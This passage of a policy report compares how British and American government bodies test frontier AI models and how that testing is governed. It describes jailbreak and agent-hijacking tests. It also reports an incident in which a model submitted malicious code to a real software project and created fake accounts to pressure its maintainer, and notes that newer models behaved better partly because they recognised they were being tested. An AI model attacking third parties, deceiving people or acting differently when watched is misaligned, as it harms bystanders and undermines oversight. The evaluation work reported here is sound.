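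The institute's published research areas are broader than the word "security" suggests. They include both misuse, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack, and the behaviour of the models themselves. Researchers study alignment, meaning how reliably a system behaves as its developers intend, and control, meaning how people could supervise a system that doesn't. In research on autonomy, they test whether models can copy themselves, do AI research alone or evade attempts to restrain them. The institute also studies how AI influences people's opinions and how society could become more resilient as AI spreads.

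Much of the testing runs on Inspect, software that the UK institute wrote and released for free in 2024. An Inspect test has three parts. A dataset holds the tasks, often with the correct answers. A "solver" gives each task to the model and can let it use tools, such as a command line, over many steps. A "scorer" marks the result by comparing it with the answer, running a check (such as whether the model obtained a hidden password) or asking another model to grade it. Risky tasks run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching real systems. Inspect logs everything, so another team can repeat the test on a different model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect.

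In tests of safeguards, by contrast, the staff play the attacker. They look for a "jailbreak", a way of wording or disguising requests that gets a model to answer what it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required had risen steeply. For two models released six months apart, expert testers needed about 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. The second model's safeguards therefore delayed the testers but did not stop them.

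The institute publishes research papers, tools, blog posts and summaries of trends, but it has often kept the details of company tests private. Its first set of results, in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colours. Developers are more willing to hand over an unreleased product if the details stay private, and publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. This secrecy also means that outsiders can rarely check whether a company fixed what the testers found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, relying on the science ministry's annual report, say the tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

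### Two evaluations

In a 2026 study, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. For each open model, testers found a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. The institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

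The two ranges overlap, and two new models in one field are weak evidence of a trend. But the finding matters for a body that works by agreement, because safeguards on a closed model give only a few months of protection before a downloadable model offers similar help. Users can then remove that model's safeguards. The UK institute can test an open-weight model without permission after its release, but by then no agreement with the developer can recall it.

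Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from the institute, published the other study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions after the conversation with those of a control group and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims made by the models.

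Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive methods worked largely by packing conversations with factual claims, and they tended to make those claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, which most voters avoid, so the effects outside an experiment could be much smaller. An agency with a narrow security mandate would probably not have run this study.

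### What the change of name removed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

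Both statements are partly true. Bias was on the founding list but was dropped from the official priorities, which removed most of the overlap between the institute and the ICO. Cyber misuse, dangerous chemistry and biology, safeguards and loss of control had been priorities since 2023 and remained so, and the research on human influence also continued. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the renaming as a real change of mandate. This is accurate for the official remit but overstated for the testing, because the older programme largely continued.

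The timing suggests a political motive. Kyle announced the new name three days after the Paris AI summit, where Britain and the US had both declined to sign the closing declaration and the American vice president had criticised excessive regulation. Ministers may have wanted a name that would appeal to the US government. They could also have wanted the name to describe the work staff were already doing.

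### Access by agreement

The UK institute has no legal right to access companies' models. Its access depends on what companies agreed at the Bletchley summit and on later memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent that courts do not normally enforce. Kyle announced one with Anthropic on the day of the renaming. The government signed another with OpenAI in July 2025, and the institute extended its research partnership with Google DeepMind that December. According to its website, these relationships give it access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to how companies develop them.

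This is close to the way the Alkali Inspectorate dealt with factory owners in Vogel's account, through private talks among technical people. The testers see systems that no outsider could otherwise study, and the company gets free expert advice and can say that a government has examined its product. The arrangement works less well when the two disagree. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report on AI safety, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

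In September 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister confirmed that it was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, described weeks of talks with companies and the US government, from a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

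Although the institute offers free testing, reaching agreements with companies took a great deal of diplomacy. It also exposed a limit on the institute's access that legislation might not remove. A British law could require an American company to hand over a model, but if the US government wanted the opposite, the company would have to choose which government to follow.

### The test of July 2026

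During a cybersecurity test by the UK institute in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) states that no harm resulted. Anthropic's own assessment the same month called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

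Staff later replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

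The incident was awkward for the institute, which exists to find such behaviour before it reaches the public. The maintainer had not agreed to take part, and the sandbox had a working internet connection, so it provided very little isolation. The incident also raised the question of who supervises a government tester, since the institute designed the test, ran it, investigated it and published the findings. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's conduct, but the Commons committee points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Britain therefore has no statutory conditions on how a public body may test a dangerous model.

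The UK institute published an unflattering account and worked to find the cause, which is more than a purely defensive organisation would have done. But this is a poor substitute for outside review, which would matter more if the institute gained power over companies. If it fined a developer for letting a model escape a test environment, for example, it would have to explain its own record.

### The move towards legal powers

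Despite Labour's manifesto promise, the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, contained no AI bill. The powers now before Parliament are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their digital suppliers.

Amendments published in August 2026 would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a particular technology vendor or to remove its products. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government adapted these powers from the ones it had used against Huawei and dropped some of their transparency rules. Ministers would not have to name the vendor in public or send it a copy of the order.

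Pressure for AI-specific measures grew in the autumn. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The government had trouble agreeing on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

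On 12 October, ministers extended the work of two pilot programmes that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments and other public bodies. They also began planning a response to serious incidents involving AI agents and said they would consider how organisations should report near misses. In the Cabinet Office announcement, the minister advised companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to order them to follow this advice.

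A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its AI amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Ministers make secondary legislation under an act, usually with less parliamentary scrutiny. Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as allowing ministers to carry out inspections and tests, require developers to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer could come within scope as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or a data centre used its model.

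The two descriptions are compatible, since a wide power can have a modest stated purpose. The clause's practical effect will depend on the later rules. If Smith is right about how models come into scope, the clause has a gap that matters for the UK institute. A model becomes a critical supplier's product when an essential service relies on it, which normally happens after release. The clause might therefore be more useful for investigating a model already in use than for getting early access to a new one.

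None of this was law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also indirectly give the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, a role again. Data centre operators and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems, would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send the Commissioner a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would also receive the notifications.

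*Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November, goes much further than the bill. The committee's members, who come from three parties, identify ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable. It has no statutory power to obtain models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no rule that developers must produce safety evidence before release. Companies face no specific controls on how they train, contain and use models internally. They have no general duty to report AI incidents, and ministers cannot stop a deployment. The remaining gaps concern models whose release cannot be undone, compensation for people who suffer harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

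The bill would help with incident reports and perhaps with access. The August amendments come close to a power to stop deployment because a minister could forbid a customer, such as a hospital, to use a model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for the public, and a separate regulator to oversee companies. It also supports an international convention, partly because it concedes that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

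In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November, the UK institute's directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Verification might mean placing outside experts inside the companies. Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and did not announce a bill.

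### Whether the tester should become a regulator

One argument for giving the UK institute legal powers is that few people can test a frontier model well, and most of those in the British government already work at the institute. A new regulator would have to compete for the same recruits or rely on the institute's findings. Legal powers would also let the institute act on its findings. At present, if its testers concluded that a model could help someone make a weapon and the company disagreed, they could do little except warn ministers and argue.

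The main argument against making the UK institute a regulator is that companies tell an adviser things they would hide from a regulator. Developers let the institute study how they build models partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If it could fine them, company lawyers would probably attend the technical meetings and the institute's staff would learn less. A regulatory role would also create a conflict of interest, because the institute helps companies strengthen their safeguards and would sometimes be judging its own advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see an advantage in the institute's position outside both AI superpowers, which could make it an impartial mediator in technical disputes.

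Smith objects to the powers themselves, whoever holds them. Britain depends on foreign models, including for cyber defence, and developers might release them later in a country that demands inspections. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The comparison is a fair warning, but it is weak evidence about testing powers, because Britain had no such powers when the delays occurred. Other laws or commercial reasons must have caused them.

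Separating the two roles, as the committee suggests, would address much of this. Britain does the same in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. An even closer model is cybersecurity, where since 2018 the NCSC has given technical advice on protecting essential services while regulators enforce the rules. A regulator could have the power to demand a model and ask the UK institute to test it. Companies would still be warier than they are today, because the regulator might see the results. But someone other than the institute could at least review its tests, if Parliament gave the regulator that task.

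### Which predictions hold

The record to 2026 fits well with the prediction from tradition that British experts would test security risks by private agreement. But the fit depends on which tradition one chooses. Britain also had an experienced data protection regulator and a new white paper that favoured sector regulators, and neither had much influence. Rishi Sunak's government made the decisive choices among the options available from these traditions. It put the work near the prime minister, chose an investor to lead it and invited the intelligence services to take part.

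Politics explains the remit less well. The renaming came seven months after Keir Starmer took office, which fits the prediction that the remit would change with new prime ministers. But prime ministers in their first year were in charge for nearly half the period from November 2023 to November 2026, so a change at a random moment would have had a similar chance of fitting the prediction. The core testing programme also survived two changes of prime minister. The move to the Cabinet Office is too recent to show whether a different host will alter the programme.

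Anthropic, an American developer, let the UK institute test a leading model with its cyber safeguards off. If access depended mainly on bargaining power, the institute would have had good access to Google DeepMind in London and less to American developers. The quality of the testers seems to have mattered more than the location of the company. The 17-day interruption is easier to explain by bargaining power, since it showed how quickly a stronger government could affect the arrangement.

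The series of incidents with AI agents in 2026 is a more convincing trigger for the new powers than the loss of access or the EU's law. Both the minister's statement and the committee's report cite the danger of systems that act beyond their instructions. The clause came eight days after reports that access had resumed, which might suggest that ministers were responding to its loss. But a clause about incidents at essential services would be a strange remedy for that, and the minister had promised to consider such incidents before the clause appeared. The clause also does not look much like a copy of the EU's law, which applies to general-purpose models because they are on the market, whether or not essential services use them.

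The powers mostly take their form from earlier security policy. They are in a cybersecurity bill, alongside supplier bans that the government adapted from the Huawei case, and the October package limits international information sharing to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Compulsion is new for AI developers and departs from the white paper's preference for existing regulators, but British security policy had already moved from agreement to compulsion with Huawei. The committee's proposed duty to prevent harm would be a bigger change, because it would bind a developer even where no essential service or national security risk was involved.

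## United States: from measurement laboratory to classified testing

Scientists at NIST, the agency that hosts the US centre, take measurements and publish advice on how to measure. Congress founded the agency in 1901 to keep the country's weights and measures consistent. It has no general power to fine companies or ban products, so its influence depends on whether others choose to use its work. For example, many companies adopted its voluntary 2014 cybersecurity framework, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it too.

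NIST has also tested commercial facial recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers cannot see and publishes the scores under the companies' names. In 2019 it reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. NIST let police forces and other buyers decide how to respond.

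Given this history, one would expect an AI body that tests whatever companies volunteer, publishes its methods and scores, and writes guidance with industry. In a recent report, NIST still calls the American way of setting standards "private sector-led".

A second tradition, the division of computer security work between NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, suggests a different outcome, in which NIST does the open work on AI and the NSA does the secret work, with some rivalry over the boundary. In 1984 a directive from President Reagan gave the NSA a role in protecting sensitive information on civilian government computers. Congress objected, and its Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for standards on unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA, which kept responsibility for classified systems. Ten years later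 the two agencies jointly founded a programme for testing the security of commercial products, which the NSA now runs alone.

### The founding and the first agreements

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the new institute two days later. NIST was a convenient host because it had just spent 18 months writing its AI risk framework with companies and researchers, and Raimondo could open a unit there without a new law. Placing the institute at the Federal Trade Commission, which brings most federal privacy cases, would probably have worried the developers whose help it needed. The Department of Energy had secure laboratories and nuclear weapons experts, but fewer dealings with software companies.

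The institute began in NIST's usual way, with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results or include every frontier developer. The institute and its British counterpart still published reports in the winter of 2024–25 on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

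The turn towards security began under Biden. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce on national security risks with the departments of defense, energy and homeland security, and the NSA took part. At that stage, though, NIST led the group.

### New instructions in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A month later there were reports of deep staff cuts at NIST. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to study AI safety. Yet the institute survived, and its staff grew from around a dozen in 2024 to roughly 30 in August 2026.

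The renaming in June 2025 came with new instructions from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. He kept the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks but added the study of foreign systems and the defence of American companies against foreign rules. The centre also kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

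The centre's chief of staff set out five priorities in a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026). Three are economic or strategic aims that the institute did not have when it was founded in 2023: helping to spread AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The other two, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries, are closer to the institute's original work, although they concern the security of American systems more than the safety of the public.

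### The tests of Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including how far they repeated Communist Party positions. The centre published the first large result, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, that September. Staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

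The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance. The largest differences were in security. The staff hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent would read during a task, a method called agent hijacking. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models.

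Lutnick responded to the report by claiming that "American AI dominates". American models did score higher on most tests, but the comparison of safeguards needs care because the staff accessed the models differently. They downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on the centre's own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its public service. They tested closed American models through the companies' services, which can include such filters. This is a reasonable comparison for the risk of misuse, because a criminal can also download DeepSeek's models without the filters, but it is less useful to a business choosing between two finished products.

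CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method in more detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI staff downloaded it, checked their set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's own results, and ran a range of tests on it. For the capability tests, they used versions of the American models with the companies' system-level filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

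| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
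| OTIS-AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics, where all the scores were close to the maximum, but was far behind in cyberattacks and software. PortBench is private, which makes it better evidence than the public tests.

To combine such different scores, the staff used item response theory, a statistical method also used for school tests. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the pattern of successes and failures. A gain of 400 points on the centre's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would then have a chance of about 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about level in cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.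 The UK institute separately estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, which agrees fairly well with the US results.

The safeguard tests had mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But when the staff gave it ten multi-step attack-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. However, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

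### Industrial policy or security policy

Parts of these evaluations make sense only as industrial policy. The price of using DeepSeek has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes Z.ai's revenue ($105 million in 2025) and the roughly tenfold rise in its market value since January, figures better suited to a report for investors. American developers can also use the results against a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's critique of Z.ai's next model, cites the centre's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

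The cyber and hijacking tests have a clear security purpose. For example, an American hospital that builds an agent on one of these models needs to know whether a malicious email could take over the agent. The centre has also agreed to support evaluation for USAi, a government programme that gives federal agencies access to AI, so the centre's results could affect what those agencies buy.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, valued the reports for both reasons. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter of June 2026, in which he wrote that they help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems and help American companies compete. These aims would conflict if the centre found that a Chinese model was safer than an American one. The centre faced a milder version of this conflict when it assessed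 GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model. It reported that the model was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, though less resistant than the closed American ones. Economic rivalry seems to have influenced which models the centre tests and reports on more than it has influenced the scores.

### The agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it publicly. The centre was then between leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had become director that month, but the White House removed him after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

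On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which covered testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The centre now had agreements with five of the largest American developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails.

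A few days later the announcement disappeared from the centre's website. Gold reported for CNN in August, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order the president planned to sign. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. Removing the notice didn't cancel the agreements, and the centre continued to test models.

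### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens by praising American companies and condemning "overly burdensome regulation". Much of it concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, the part on frontier models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing the models.

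The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for that system. They begin with a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

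The same agencies must design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government then choose those partners together. This early release is meant to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure use the model to strengthen their defences before criminals have anything similar. The public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed officials 90 days of access, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

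A company can decline at any stage. Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, identified three ways a voluntary system could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem.

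NIST keeps a small role. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The NSA director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model, and the order does not mention the US centre. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group.

The ban on licensing also limits only Section 3. Later in June, Lutnick used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic, which had just released Fable, a public version of Mythos with additional safeguards. The Commerce Department was concerned that people could get around the safeguards, and its order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as in effect a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers. The dispute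 ended with Anthropic releasing the models widely, but it showed that the government could stop a release without a new AI law.

Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and the centre seems to have tested it days before the withdrawal. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of an argument among the president's senior advisers. Export controls are an old instrument of American security policy, and a different bureau of the Commerce Department administers them. The department could therefore draw on either its measurement tradition or its export control tradition, and its secretary chose export controls, which have legal force, for the most urgent decision of the year.

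### The halt to publication

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The directive came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing and share its findings inside the government.

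The pause was either partial or temporary. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The same month, it and the UK institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluated a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A report on GLM-5.3 followed in September. CAISI was still publishing reports on Chinese models and guidance on testing methods, so the November Associated Press story carried by ABC News was too broad in stating that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

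Every evaluation of a named model on NIST's list of the centre's news since the June 2025 renaming concerns a Chinese model. The centre had therefore stopped publishing stand-alone reports on American models before the order of June 2026. Some results for American models still appear in reports on other models. The GLM-5.2 assessment included cyber scores for Mythos Preview, with its system-level filters switched off, about a month after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos. If the pause was meant to keep such information secret, officials applied it inconsistently.

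### Money, leadership and the White House

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different money. Congress provides $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute receives. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 also includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. A loan is a weak basis for hiring permanent staff. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise annual funding from Congress to $20 million, write the centre's role into law and call for a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of AI companies.

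Fall resigned after a few months, so the centre lost two directors in 2026. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been serving as the centre's acting director while also running NIST. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask about the vacancy. A policy expert told CNN that the post needs someone with technical knowledge, political skill and a strong enough reputation to attract good researchers. The removal of Burns, who had come from a leading developer, may have made such people less willing to apply.

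The autumn name change had little visible effect on the work, but it showed how readily the White House could alter details of a laboratory that had long kept some distance from politics. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes a new task force that brings together federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner. The White House mentioned the force in its statement to the Associated Press about the centre, but did not explain how the two would work together.

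Officials have also resisted requests for documents. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The national cyber director's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, House Science Committee Democrats complained in *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) that the Commerce Department had not produced a single document they had requested in nearly two years. Congress has therefore had trouble checking the department that hosts the centre, though the requests cover the whole department and so don't show special secrecy about AI.

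### Secrecy and independence

Governments have good reasons to classify a cyber benchmark. A realistic test of whether a model can break into a power station's network has to draw on how real attackers do it, and the NSA knows more about that than any public laboratory. Publishing the tasks would teach attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to share unreleased models, as it seems to in Britain.

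But a secret threshold is hard to challenge. In August, two months after the order, people at AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review. Independent researchers can't check a classified benchmark for mistakes the way they can check the centre's published tests. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for spies. The NSA's secrecy rules could also complicate the testing. Gold reports that some officials considered the centre the only agency with the right staff for the work.

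The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both defends American networks and exploits weaknesses in foreign ones. NIST has dealt with this conflict before. In 2006 it approved a method that the NSA had worked on for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Outside cryptographers had warned about the method years earlier, which they could do only because the standard was public.

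The centre also has a reported informal link to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others argued that the link could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June lend this some support, since the centre had a formal place in the Commerce Department but little say in the decision about Mythos. Britain has also placed its experts near the prime minister, which can give a small agency influence. But no statute protects the US centre's staff or obliges the centre to publish, so the president's advisers could withhold findings that embarrassed them.

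Some critics think that where the tester sits in government matters less than what happens after a test. While the administration was still planning its review, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that examining a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a review designed with the companies would lack independence. In American car safety, a single agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. The US centre tests AI models and publishes some of the results, but nobody has the power to set binding standards for them.

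### NIST's habits and the new authorities

Much of CAISI's recent output resembles NIST's work over the past twenty years. In early 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft voluntary guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also as a draft for public comment. The centre has since published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI, is also a typical NIST project, since the government chose the subject and a company did the testing.

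The centre kept these habits under two presidents and three names, which is consistent with the view that its host's traditions shaped its methods. But the habits may also have lasted partly because nobody powerful objected to them, since a guide to benchmark statistics does not delay a product or reveal a secret. Decisions with higher stakes, such as the withdrawal of Mythos and the designation of covered models, went to the White House, the commerce secretary and the NSA.

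Political leadership better explains the remit. If it shaped the remit, the remit should have changed after a new president took office in January 2025, and it did within five months. The 2026 changes also came weeks after a shock, the announcement of Mythos in April. But politics does not explain why an administration that revoked Biden's order kept his institute, its agreements and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. The institute's specialists already had working relationships and were probably too useful to lose, which is the kind of advantage Pierson describes in established institutions.

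The security agencies have taken over more of NIST's authority than of its testing. The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that in July 2026 the centre still had access to leading American models with their system-level filters off. The NSA already works with the centre, and in August officials were still arguing about which of the two should do the tests.

The new division of labour also resembles the one in the 1987 Act, with open standards at NIST and classified work at the NSA. This precedent for the NSA's role gives the inherited-tradition explanation some renewed support. That support is limited, because an analyst unaware of the 2026 order might well have emphasised the facial recognition tests and predicted published scores for American models. The older arrangement was also more secure, because Congress wrote it into law after a public argument with the president. The NSA's authority to designate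 frontier models rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke on taking office.

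## European Union: an evaluator that can compel and fine

EU product safety law requires manufacturers to do most of the compliance work. A company that makes toys, lifts or medical devices must assess the risks of each product, check it against legal requirements and prepare technical documents before selling it. For many products, the company can then declare its own compliance and attach the CE mark. Riskier products must be checked by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved. Public authorities mostly get involved later, when they inspect goods already on sale and can order a withdrawal or recall.

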